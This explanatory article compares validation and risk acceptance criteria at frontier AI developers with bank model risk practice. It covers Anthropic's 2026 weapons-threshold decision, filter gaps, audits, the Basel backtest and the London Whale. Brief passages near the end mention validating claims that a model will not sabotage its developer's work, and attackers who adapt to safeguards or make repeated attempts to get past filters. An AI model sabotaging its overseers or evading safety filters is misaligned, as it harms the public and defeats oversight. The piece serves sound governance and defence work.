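# Independent validation and risk acceptance criteria for frontier AI developers

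## What it means to validate and to accept a risk from an AI model

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of these models can help a user with dangerous work, such as developing a weapon or breaking into computer networks, so the developer has to decide whether the risk is low enough to keep training the model, use it or release it. An acceptance criterion is a rule, written before the assessment, that sets what level of risk is acceptable and how to judge it. In validation, people who did not build the model or write the risk assessment check whether the evidence supports the claims made. Banks have validated their financial models under supervisory guidance since 2011, and aircraft makers and nuclear operators work to fixed limits on risk. AI developers took up both practices only in the 2020s, and they still write most of the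 rules themselves.

### A release decision in June 2026

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, faced such a decision in June 2026, with a finished model, results from biology and chemistry tests, and a launch on 9 June. Its safety policy included a threshold, CB-2, which a model crosses if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new kind of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the model, gives evidence both for and against the model having crossed this threshold.

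The strongest sign of a crossing came from an exercise on crop disease. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had the model and 16 hours to design a defence against an imagined engineered plant pathogen. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs, and graders thought the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic read this as a hint that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But with only six pairs, luck alone would put generalists in both top places one time in five if the two groups were equally good. No pair worked without the model, so the exercise cannot show how large the specialists' lead would otherwise have been.

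By contrast, when five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. They saw few new ideas from the model, and it sometimes carried out plans even after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic also could not check before launch whether the model's biological designs would work in practice.

Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of CB-2 but was "near the border". Under its procedure, subject experts write up the findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on what the findings mean for the company's risk assessment. Anthropic then released the model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for everyone, has classifiers (automatic filters) that divert requests for advanced biology to an older model. Claude Mythos 5, with the filters lifted in some areas, went only to vetted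 users. Anthropic set the filters to err on the side of blocking so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly", according to its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The company rated the remaining catastrophic risk from novel weapons as "low, but higher than for any previous model, and with significant uncertainty". Five months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) kept the same division between a filtered and a restricted model.

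### The five stages of risk management

ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, gives this kind of decision an order. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, follow the standard's structure and divide the work into five stages:

1. Planning sets the scope, the objectives and the criteria for an acceptable risk. Anthropic did this part when it wrote the definition of CB-2.
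2. Identification finds the sources of risk and the events that could follow. Anthropic separated known weapons in the hands of people with basic scientific training from new weapons developed by expert teams.
3. Analysis estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The exercises and trials in biology belong here.
4. Evaluation compares the result of the analysis with the criteria from the planning stage, and ends in a yes or a no.
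5. Mitigation lowers the risk, for example with filters or limits on access. The developer then analyses and evaluates again, until the risk is acceptable or it gives up the release.

A developer sets its acceptance criteria in the first stage and applies them in the fourth. It deliberately sets them early because people who choose criteria after seeing the results, days before a launch, already know which criteria would let them launch.

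The June decision also shows how much a rule written in advance can leave to judgment. Anthropic thought the model might now replace world-class experts "in a few areas", but the definition of CB-2 does not specify how many areas are enough, so two careful people could have read the same results and disagreed about whether the model met it.

CB-2 is also a capability threshold, a level of ability that stands in for risk, and Ziosi and colleagues regard this difficulty as general among AI developers. US aviation, by contrast, has a criterion for risk itself: failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. The likelihood that somebody will cause a catastrophe with a model depends not only on whether it can replace a specialist, but also on who wants to cause one, what the filters stop and how well the company guards the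 model against theft. Anthropic conceded that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unfiltered model. It called the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, "low" without giving a probability, which makes it hard for an outsider to say what finding would have changed the decision from yes to no.

The fourth stage also happens more than once. By September 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its rating of the catastrophic risk from misaligned model behaviour from very low to low, because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

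### Evaluation, validation, audit and assurance

AI researchers use "evaluation" to mean a test of a model, while in ISO 31000 it means comparing a risk with the criteria. One of Anthropic's evaluations, in the researchers' sense, was a set of virology questions with images, on which Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and human experts averaged 0.221. SecureBio, an independent organisation that helped to write those questions, also tests models for biological risk before their release. A score like Mythos 5's shows that the model beats experts at exam questions, but a conclusion about weapons needs further argument.

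Validation examines that argument. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and reviews developers' claims about them, did this for a section of the risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. In that section, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) read non-public material as well as the report, and judged in its original review that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. That judgment does not mean the risk was higher than Anthropic claimed.

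An audit is wider and more systematic. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to establish that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard. If a developer claims that its biological filters cover its traffic, for example, an auditor would check the logs for each channel. Such a check would have found a gap at Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced some 133 million exchanges. Better tests of the filters would not have revealed the gap, because the filters were off on those platforms.

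Assurance is the confidence that other people can reasonably take from such work. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a small trial, far from frontier AI, of an assurance process for a public agency's housing allocation tool. The researchers mapped who was responsible for what, interviewed those people, scored the system against good practice and wrote a report modelled on those of accountants. A reader's confidence should depend on what the reviewers saw and what they had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. They place the best current practice in AI at the lowest. At the highest, which is not yet feasible, auditors could rule out material deception by the company.

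Usage of these terms varies. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026), a proposed framework for continuous checks on AI systems, treats validation as a step in an audit where the auditor decides whether a claim is acceptable under outside criteria. It uses "verification" for the narrower check against a policy or threshold.

### Why a company's own tests are not enough

A developer gains from a favourable validation result. It competes on speed and market position while also deciding when its own product is too risky to sell, and Brundage and colleagues describe how this puts pressure on safety staff to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. Anthropic has partly addressed this conflict with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it created so that people with no financial stake in the company would choose some of its directors. The Trust can influence who runs the company, but it does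 not test models.

The other problem would remain even if everyone involved were disinterested. People who design, run and interpret a test share the assumptions behind it, which makes those assumptions hard for them to notice. Anthropic discounted its model's impressive biology results partly on the grounds that AI usually does worse in real work than on well-specified tests. It acknowledged that it knew this effect best from software engineering, but believed that it held in biology too. That may well be right, but the assumption favoured release, and a validator would want evidence for it from biology.

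There is some evidence that outside checks help. Brundage and colleagues report that two government bodies that test frontier models, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Several of them work for organisations that sell or carry out such reviews, so they also have an interest, but fixes made before release are fairly concrete evidence.

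Internal tests are still useful because insiders know the model and can see everything. In June 2026, the most worrying evidence about Mythos 5 came from Anthropic's own programme. Outside assessors are often less independent than they seem. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies of early audits in which the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and could sometimes block publication of a bad result. Reviewers also need access to non-public material, which only the developer can grant. A validator who lacks either independence or access can add only a little to what the company already says about itself.

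### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. It sets out the developer's thresholds, the safeguards that each one triggers and the people who decide. Anthropic published the first prominent one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy borrowed graded safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. More capable models would need stronger protections, and the company would pause if it could not provide them. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, written well before its models came near the dangerous abilities it covers, so that the company would have a plan when they did.

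At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made promises to governments that were not legally binding. Each company promised to publish such a framework, to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level.

The frameworks have changed what companies do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stronger protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make weapons, though it had not shown that the model could. But a company can also rewrite its own framework. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy, two months after the company had found a model close to the old threshold.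 Revisions can be improvements, since early thresholds were often vague, but a reader who wants to know whether a company kept to its criteria has to check which version applied at the time.

### The EU Code of Practice

European law now requires much of what began as promises in the developers' frameworks. The AI Act, the EU's general AI law, obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most advanced abilities, but gives little detail on how. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice to fill that gap. The part relevant to risk decisions is its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted over nine months. The chapter applies to models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its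 drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it, and warned that the threshold could soon cover hundreds of models if it isn't updated.

A company that signs commits to a safety framework that includes acceptance criteria, and to a cycle that closely follows ISO 31000. The company identifies the risks, analyses them and determines whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It reports what it has done to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

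Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says signing brings a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a company that follows the Code complies with the law. The Act itself reserves that presumption for formal European standards, and lets providers rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until those standards exist. In July 2025 Meta announced that it would not sign, and OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support. Those four had signed by the start of August, as had Amazon and Microsoft. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

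The EU's Code of Practice lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable, whereas in aviation the regulator decides. In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Henry Papadatos, who commented on drafts of the Code, welcomes its requirements that developers set risk levels in advance and bring in independent evaluators, but points out that they still choose which level is acceptable.

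## How banks validate their models

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, value securities that seldom trade and work out how much capital they need to absorb losses. Bank supervisors define a model more narrowly than AI researchers do, as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to input data to produce estimates. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. Misuse matters as much as error, because a model that predicts defaults well among salaried homeowners can be badly wrong when a bank applies it to property developers.

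In the US, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model validation in 2000. In April 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued the broader *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which also covers model development and use. Bankers know it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The FDIC, which insures deposits, adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is about a third as long and softer in tone, but it keeps most of the procedure.

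### From the inventory to the first use

In a bank where every department builds its own models, the people responsible for checking them may not know about a new one, such as a model that estimates how likely each mortgage applicant is to default. Banks therefore keep an inventory of the models they use, are developing or have recently retired. The Federal Reserve and OCC suggested in 2011 that each entry give the model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible for developing and validating it, the dates of past and planned validations, and how long the bank expects the model to remain valid. A variant that needs its own validation gets its own entry.

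The bank then rates the model by materiality, so that it can concentrate on the models whose errors would do the most harm. Under SR 26-2, materiality combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much weight the model's output has in business decisions, which a bank can often measure, for instance by the size of the portfolio. Purpose requires more judgment. A model that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement or manage its financial risks ranks above one that does neither. If the mortgage model governs $20 billion of lending, it is material on both counts. A model that forecasts how many customers will visit a branch is probably immaterial, and the bank may only list it and watch for changes that would make it material.

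Materiality is separate from what the agencies call inherent risk, which grows with a model's complexity, its assumptions and the weaknesses of its data. A model's overall risk depends on both. Banks should also consider their models together, because ten models that rely on the same house price forecast can all go wrong at once.

Validators of a material model start by assessing its conceptual soundness. They read the developers' documents, which should be detailed enough for someone who has never seen the model to understand it, and judge whether the theory, data and assumptions suit the model's purpose. For the mortgage model, they would check whether the data include a period of falling house prices. They also vary the inputs. If a tiny change in an applicant's income makes the estimated risk of default jump, the model may be unstable.

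Outcomes analysis compares a model's estimates with what happened. Back-testing is a form of outcomes analysis that uses data from a period the developers did not use to build the model. If the model gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of defaulting within a year, about 200 should have defaulted, and validators need an explanation if 300 did. Many models forecast over much longer periods, so a full back-test may not be possible for years. For these models, the Federal Reserve and OCC recommended early-warning measures to complement the full back-test. For mortgages, one such measure could be missed payments in the first few months.

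Once the model is in use, staff keep checking that the data feeds are accurate, that nobody has changed the code without approval, and that customers and markets still resemble those the developers had in mind. They also track overrides, cases where loan officers set the model's answer aside. If officers override the model often, or consistently get better results when they do, it probably needs rebuilding. Comparing the model with another one can also help, although the agencies warned in 2011 that a close match might give a bank false comfort.

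These checks do little good if the people making them cannot or will not object. The 2011 guidance therefore rests on what the Federal Reserve and OCC called effective challenge: critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. It requires incentives, competence and influence. Validators should have no stake in whether the model passes, and the bank can tie their pay to the quality of their reviews. They need enough technical skill to follow the developers' reasoning, and explicit authority to take their findings to more senior people. The agencies suggested that banks show validators' influence by recording cases in which validation led them to change a model or how they used it. SR 26-2 keeps the principle and makes it conditional on expertise, independence and organisational standing.

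A model's users also challenge it, but the agencies did not want banks to rely on them, because users rarely question an error in their favour. For example, a lending team whose bonuses grow with loan volume will soon notice if a model is too strict but may never notice if it is too lenient.

Under the 2011 guidance, if validators find significant deficiencies in a model, the bank should not use it, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until the developers have fixed them. If the developers cannot fix them, the bank should reject the model. A bank can also allow for uncertainty by adding a safety margin, such as raising every estimated default rate by a fifth. The Federal Reserve and OCC accepted such margins but expected banks to show that the margins work. An extreme value taken from a badly estimated distribution may not be cautious.

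Sometimes a bank uses a model before validation is finished. The Federal Reserve cites an urgent business need as a possible reason. The bank should then tell the people concerned about the model's limitations, and restrict its use or watch its performance more closely. The 2011 guidance also provided for deadlines for completing the validation. The imagined bank might use its mortgage model for 90 days, only on loans below $300,000, with an underwriter reading every file.

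Internal auditors examine the whole process and leave the testing of individual models to the validators. They check whether the inventory is complete, whether validations took place on time, whether the limits on use are working, and whether validators have the skill and standing to object. They report their findings to the board. Under the 2011 guidance, an auditor who has done validation work should not help assess the overall process.

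A bank that buys a model from a vendor still has to validate its own use of it. If the vendor keeps the code and data secret, the bank has to rely more on varying the inputs, comparing the model with other models and checking its results against the bank's own outcomes. The bank can also hire outsiders to do the validation, but the Federal Reserve and OCC wanted the scope of that work in writing and someone inside the bank who could understand and evaluate the results.

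### What changed in April 2026

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is relevant to smaller banks mainly if they have many complex models or unusual lines of business. The 2011 guidance applied to banks of every size, with lighter expectations for small ones.

The larger change concerns enforcement. According to SR 26-2, failure to comply with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's summary page, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), adds the word "alone" to this sentence, and a footnote in the guidance explains that supervisors can still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. So an examiner cannot fault a bank merely for skipping a recommended step, but can do so if the omission makes the bank unsafe.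 The law firm Davis Polk describes this as a deliberate break with the past, since examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law.

The agencies also state that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk management. This is partly a change of emphasis, since they already wrote in 2011 that independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes", and SR 26-2 still counts independence among the conditions of effective challenge. But the agencies have dropped several firm expectations, including a review of every model at least once a year, a section on the duties of directors and senior managers, and the explicit statement that control staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use. The new guidance does not cover generative AI.

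There is a reasonable case for loosening the rules. Davis Polk reports that many people found the 2011 guidance too prescriptive yet unclear in important places. A small bank gains little from revalidating a simple, stable model every year, and the OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to. But a poor validation does no visible harm until the model fails, so a supervisor who waits for signs of an unsafe practice may act too late.

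The OCC and the FDIC went further in August 2026 with a general rule on supervisory warnings and enforcement. According to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*, it directs examiners to focus on material financial risks rather than process and documentation. Sanneh (2026), in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*, says the rule shifts responsibility from supervisors to banks. Validation consists largely of process and documentation, so its quality in the US now depends more on whether banks think it is worth the money.

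### Independence, exceptions and responsibility in the UK and Canada

British and Canadian supervisors have not followed the US in this. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations in SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), which took effect on 17 May 2024. They apply to banks that have permission to calculate their regulatory capital with their own models. Canada's supervisor, OSFI, published its final *Guideline E-23* on 11 September 2025, according to Blakes' *OSFI Releases Final Guideline E-23 for Model Risk Management and AI Use*. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027, covers insurers as well as banks, and expressly includes AI in its definition of a model.

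The UK is the strictest on independence. Banks there have to show that validators report to different managers from the people who develop and own the models, and validators need access to the board or its committees so that they can raise concerns quickly. OSFI wants a review process that is independent of development, and lets banks use either their own reviewers or objective third parties, but it does not prescribe reporting lines. The US agencies now prescribe even less. A separate reporting line prevents the developers' boss from deciding on validators' promotions, though it cannot make validators competent. An outsider can also verify the reporting line from an organisation chart, whereas the rigour of a review is much harder to judge from outside.

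The Prudential Regulation Authority also defines exceptions. A bank makes one if it uses a model without approval or validation, uses it outside its intended purpose, or keeps using it despite persistent breaches of its performance measures or back-tests that contradict its results. For material models, the bank has to decide beforehand which exceptions it would allow. Unapproved or unintended use should be temporary and have senior management's support, and the bank should correct the model's output for known weaknesses in the meantime. For poor performance, the bank sets a maximum tolerance and the triggers for extra controls.

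OSFI gives banks more discretion. A Canadian bank may approve a model with known weaknesses if compensating safeguards are in place or if the people involved with the model justify using it. Read literally, this means a good written justification can be enough without any safeguards, and the model's users may be among those who provide it. The model's risk rating limits this discretion somewhat by determining how senior the approver must be.

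The British rules differ most from the others on who is responsible for model risk overall. Each bank must assign that responsibility to a named senior manager, or in some cases more than one, and record it in that person's statement of responsibilities. The manager should be the most senior individual responsible for the risks that the bank's models create. In Canada, senior management is responsible as a group, although the inventory names an owner, a reviewer and an approver for each significant model. SR 26-2 recommends clear roles but does not assign responsibility to a particular executive. Naming a manager lets a supervisor know whom to question after a failure. Other staff might then leave model risk to that person, and the Prudential Regulation Authority tries to prevent this by keeping owners, developers and users responsible for their own models.

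The boards of British banks also have to set a "model risk appetite", which includes thresholds for acceptable performance and a tolerance for errors. These are acceptance criteria that the bank chooses itself. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (April 2026) clarified that a bank has 12 months to meet the British principles after it gets permission to use its own capital models.

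### The Basel backtest

Supervisors have themselves set the threshold for models of trading losses. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and supervisors agree on international standards, did so in 1996 in a document on backtesting that accompanied its new capital rules for market risk. These models produce a figure called value-at-risk. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk at the 99% level is $100 million, the bank should lose more than that on only one trading day in a hundred. Each such day is called an exception.

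Each quarter the bank counts the exceptions over the last 250 trading days, roughly a year. A correct model should produce an average of 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions. The model is in the green zone with 0 to 4 exceptions, the yellow zone with 5 to 9, and the red zone with 10 or more.

The count will vary by luck even if the model is perfect. If exceptions on different days are independent, the binomial distribution gives the probability of exactly *k* exceptions:

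P(*k*) = C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250 − *k*)

Here C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. For *k* = 0, the probability is 0.99^250, or about 8.1%. The probabilities for *k* = 0 to 4 add up to 89.2%, so a correct model has a 10.8% chance of falling in the yellow or red zone. The table shows these probabilities with the multipliers that determine the bank's capital requirement under the 1996 rules and under the revised rules that the Committee completed in 2019.

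| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Probability if the model is correct | Multiplier, 1996 rules | Multiplier, 2019 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 89.2% | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Yellow | 6.7% | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow | 2.7% | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Yellow | 1.0% | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Yellow | 0.3% | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Yellow | 0.08% | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 0.025% | 4.00 | 2.00 |

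Under the 1996 rules, the bank's capital requirement was normally its average ten-day value-at-risk over the previous 60 days, multiplied by the number in the table. If that average was $200 million, the bank needed $600 million of capital in the green zone, $730 million with seven exceptions, and $800 million with ten.

The zones also set the burden of proof. A correct model has a one-in-4,000 chance of producing ten exceptions, so in the red zone supervisors presume the model is faulty, raise the multiplier automatically and expect the bank to start improving the model at once. Five exceptions could well be bad luck. In the yellow zone the multiplier is still expected to rise, but the bank can try to persuade its supervisor that the model is sound and that, for example, a sudden, unforeseeable market move caused the losses.

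False alarms are fairly common under this rule. Over ten separate years, a bank with a perfect model would have a 68% chance of landing in yellow or red at least once. Failing to catch a model that understates risk is more worrying. If losses exceeded the model's figure on 2% of days instead of 1%, the model would still be in the green zone 44% of the time. At 3% of days, it would still pass in about one year out of eight. A stricter limit would catch more bad models but penalise more good ones, and with only 250 observations this trade-off is unavoidable. The Committee handled it with a middle zone in which the penalty grows gradually.

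Exceptions are not fully independent of one another, because markets have calm and turbulent spells. A model that adapts slowly can produce five exceptions in two weeks and none for the rest of the year. The Federal Reserve and OCC therefore advised banks to look for clusters of exceptions as well as count them.

Under the 2019 rules, the penalties for exceptions are almost unchanged as a proportion of the capital requirement. Seven exceptions add 22% under both sets of rules, and ten add a third. The additions to the multiplier are about half what they were, but the multiplier now applies to a different measure, expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. A newer test applies to each trading desk. If a desk has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level within a year, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, it can no longer use the bank's model to calculate its capital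 requirement and has to use the supervisors' standard formula, which usually gives a higher figure.

### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies default. The trades were made by the London branch of its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, and were so large that other traders called one trader there the London Whale. A January 2013 report by a task force of JPMorgan's own management and *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, both describe how a value-at-risk model contributed to the loss.

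In mid-January 2012 the office's growing positions pushed it over its own value-at-risk limit and pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit for four days in a row. The bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit to $140 million, and the bank did not make the traders cut their positions. Meanwhile, the office hurried to bring in a new model it had been developing for months. Staff there believed the old one exaggerated the risk. When the new model took effect at the end of January, the office's reported value-at-risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, according to the Senate report, which ended the breach. The traders kept buying, and the portfolio grew from a net $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March.

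JPMorgan had an independent team, the Model Review Group, that had to approve new models, and SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months. The task force found that the group required only limited back-testing and did not adequately compare the results of the old and new models. The developer had never built a value-at-risk model and had little support. The group knew that someone had to copy data by hand into the spreadsheets that ran the calculation, and called this process "error prone", but it approved the model before the Chief Investment Office had automated the process. The task force saw some evidence that the group had hurried because of pressure from the office, and thought this may have made it more willing to overlook the flaws.

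One of the spreadsheet errors was a simple mistake in calculating how much a rate had moved. The developer meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new values, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or 4.8%, instead of 10/105, or 9.5%. The task force concluded that this error probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the value-at-risk.

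A thorough back-test would probably have settled the argument over the two models. If the old model was right and daily profits and losses roughly followed a normal distribution, losses would have exceeded a figure half as large on about 12% of days. That is some 30 exceptions a year, three times the number that puts a model in the red zone. If the old model was too cautious, as the office believed, there would have been far fewer exceptions.

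In May 2012, the bank returned to the old model and corrected the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter to $129 million, from the $67 million it had reported to investors in April. According to the Senate report, JPMorgan had told the OCC about the January breach and the coming model change, and the OCC raised no objection at the time.

A sound model might not have prevented the losses on its own. Between January and April 2012, the office breached the limits and warning levels on its five risk measures more than 330 times, according to the Senate investigators. Managers repeatedly responded by raising the limit or disputing the measure, so they might have done the same with a correct value-at-risk figure.

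## What carries over from banks to AI developers and what does not

Supervisors wrote their model guidance for banks, and it does not bind AI developers. A developer that wants to learn from it has to work out which parts fit. The US banking agencies faced a similar question about the AI that banks use, and in April 2026 they postponed answering it.

### Why the US guidance leaves out generative AI

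In a footnote to SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Generative AI produces text, images or code, and agentic AI takes actions such as sending payments or editing records. Traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI remain in scope. For anything the guidance doesn't cover, banks should choose controls through their general risk management. The OCC announced that the agencies would soon issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

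*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) counts the exclusion as a gap because autonomous agents are already entering services that bank customers use. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the agencies left these tools out because they change too fast for a fixed framework, not because they need no governance. The footnote supports this reading because it still calls for appropriate controls, but it gives validators no method.

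On 4 November 2026 the OCC (2026) published a framework for examiners that it considers more applicable to generative and agentic systems. Following an executive order, the OCC calls AI "Super Intelligence", so the term covers ordinary chatbots too. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), an alert by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for such systems. Banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks to how fast a system changes, how much its outputs vary and how far it relies on models that a vendor keeps updating. The framework creates no new requirements for banks.

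### The procedure mostly carries over

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) examines each element of bank practice to see what suits AI agents. Nagaraj and Lee, Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, concluded that banks' way of organising the work carries over almost intact, their loss formulas carry over only in outline, and capital has no counterpart. Their analysis was about companies that deploy agents. The table below makes the same comparison for companies that train the models, where the procedure fits about as well but measurement is harder.

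| Element of bank practice | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Yes | A developer can list its models, versions and channels |
| Scrutiny scaled to stakes | Yes, with a new measure | Portfolio size does not measure harm to the public |
| Effective challenge | Yes, but it is harder | Attackers adapt to the safeguards |
| Validation before first use | Yes, but earlier | Staff use a model before its release |
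| Limits while validation is unfinished | Usually | Some steps are irreversible |
| Record of exceptions | Yes | It requires only honest record-keeping |
| Outcomes analysis | For frequent, minor failures | Catastrophes supply no data |
| Periodic revalidation | By version, not by calendar | Models change several times a year |
| Fitness for a stated purpose | Mostly not | General-purpose models have open-ended uses |
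| Capital against losses | No | Money cannot undo the worst harms |
| Examination by a supervisor | Not at present | Developers have no equivalent of bank examiners |

An AI developer's inventory needs an entry for each combination of model, safeguards and channel, because the risk depends on all three. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, are the same model with different filters. An inventory with a column for filters would probably have shown much sooner that Anthropic's biological filters were off on the platforms where contractors rate its models.

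Nagaraj and Lee would rank agents' stakes by how many steps the agents take between human checks, whether anyone can undo their actions, and how much they can reach. The OCC similarly says that a simple rule-based program with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By the same logic, an unreleased model with access to a developer's own code may deserve more scrutiny than a public chatbot.

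Effective challenge depends on the same expertise, independence and standing in an AI company as in a bank. Nagaraj and Lee see red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, as its counterpart. But real attackers change their methods once they learn what the safeguards block. Banks face a milder form of this problem, since some loan applicants lie about their income. Nagaraj and Lee advise red teams to look for attacks that do a lot of damage for little effort, such as a moderate attack on several safeguards at once, as well as the most extreme attack imaginable.

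A bank's model usually has a clear date of first use. But an AI developer's staff may use a new model to write code or run experiments well before its release, and someone could steal it during that time. If the developer claims that its model is secure against theft, or that it will not sabotage the company's work, validators need to check those claims before internal use begins. They can check claims about public misuse closer to release.

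Until validation is finished, a developer can limit who may use the model, for what and for how long, much as a bank might restrict a new mortgage model to small loans. This works only if the developer can withdraw access. It cannot do so after publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone can keep a copy.

The banks' practice of recording exceptions to their validation rules needs the least adaptation. A developer could log every launch that went ahead with a test unfinished, every channel that ran without a filter, and every model that stayed in use after crossing a warning level. An outsider could learn more from this log than from the company's published policy, because it would show how often staff departed from the policy.

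### Testing for failures that have never happened

A mortgage lender can check its forecasts against past defaults, but AI developers have no record of past catastrophes to check their forecasts against. They can count smaller failures in tests, such as dangerous requests that a filter fails to block, though they usually hope to find none.

A count of zero supports only a limited claim. Suppose a filter fails on each request with an unknown probability *p*, and testers make *n* independent requests without a failure. The probability of this clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that would still produce it 5% of the time is the solution of

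(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a filter fails less than once in 10,000 requests, they need about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one request gets through, they need about 47,000 tests in total to support the same claim.

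250 trading days are enough for the Basel backtest because it tests a claimed exception rate of one day in a hundred. Even 250 days without an exception would only show that the true rate is below 1.2%.

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can matter to a decision. The researchers tested an image classifier that looks for defects in welds. It correctly identified all 60 welds with "lack of penetration", where the weld does not reach deep enough into the joint. By the rule of three, it could still miss as many as one such weld in 20. Under the paper's illustrative costs, an unrepaired defect of this kind leads to a failure that costs about £97,500 on average. A 5% miss rate would therefore cost several thousand pounds per defective weld, while a human inspection costs £350. The researchers based their decision on a range of possible error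 rates instead of assuming the rate was zero.

The tests also have to be independent and resemble real use. If testers write 300 requests and reword each one 100 times, but the filter treats all versions of a request alike, they have 300 tests rather than 30,000 and can claim only that the failure rate is below 1%. Real attackers also do not choose requests at random. If a filter fails on one request in 10,000, someone whose program makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

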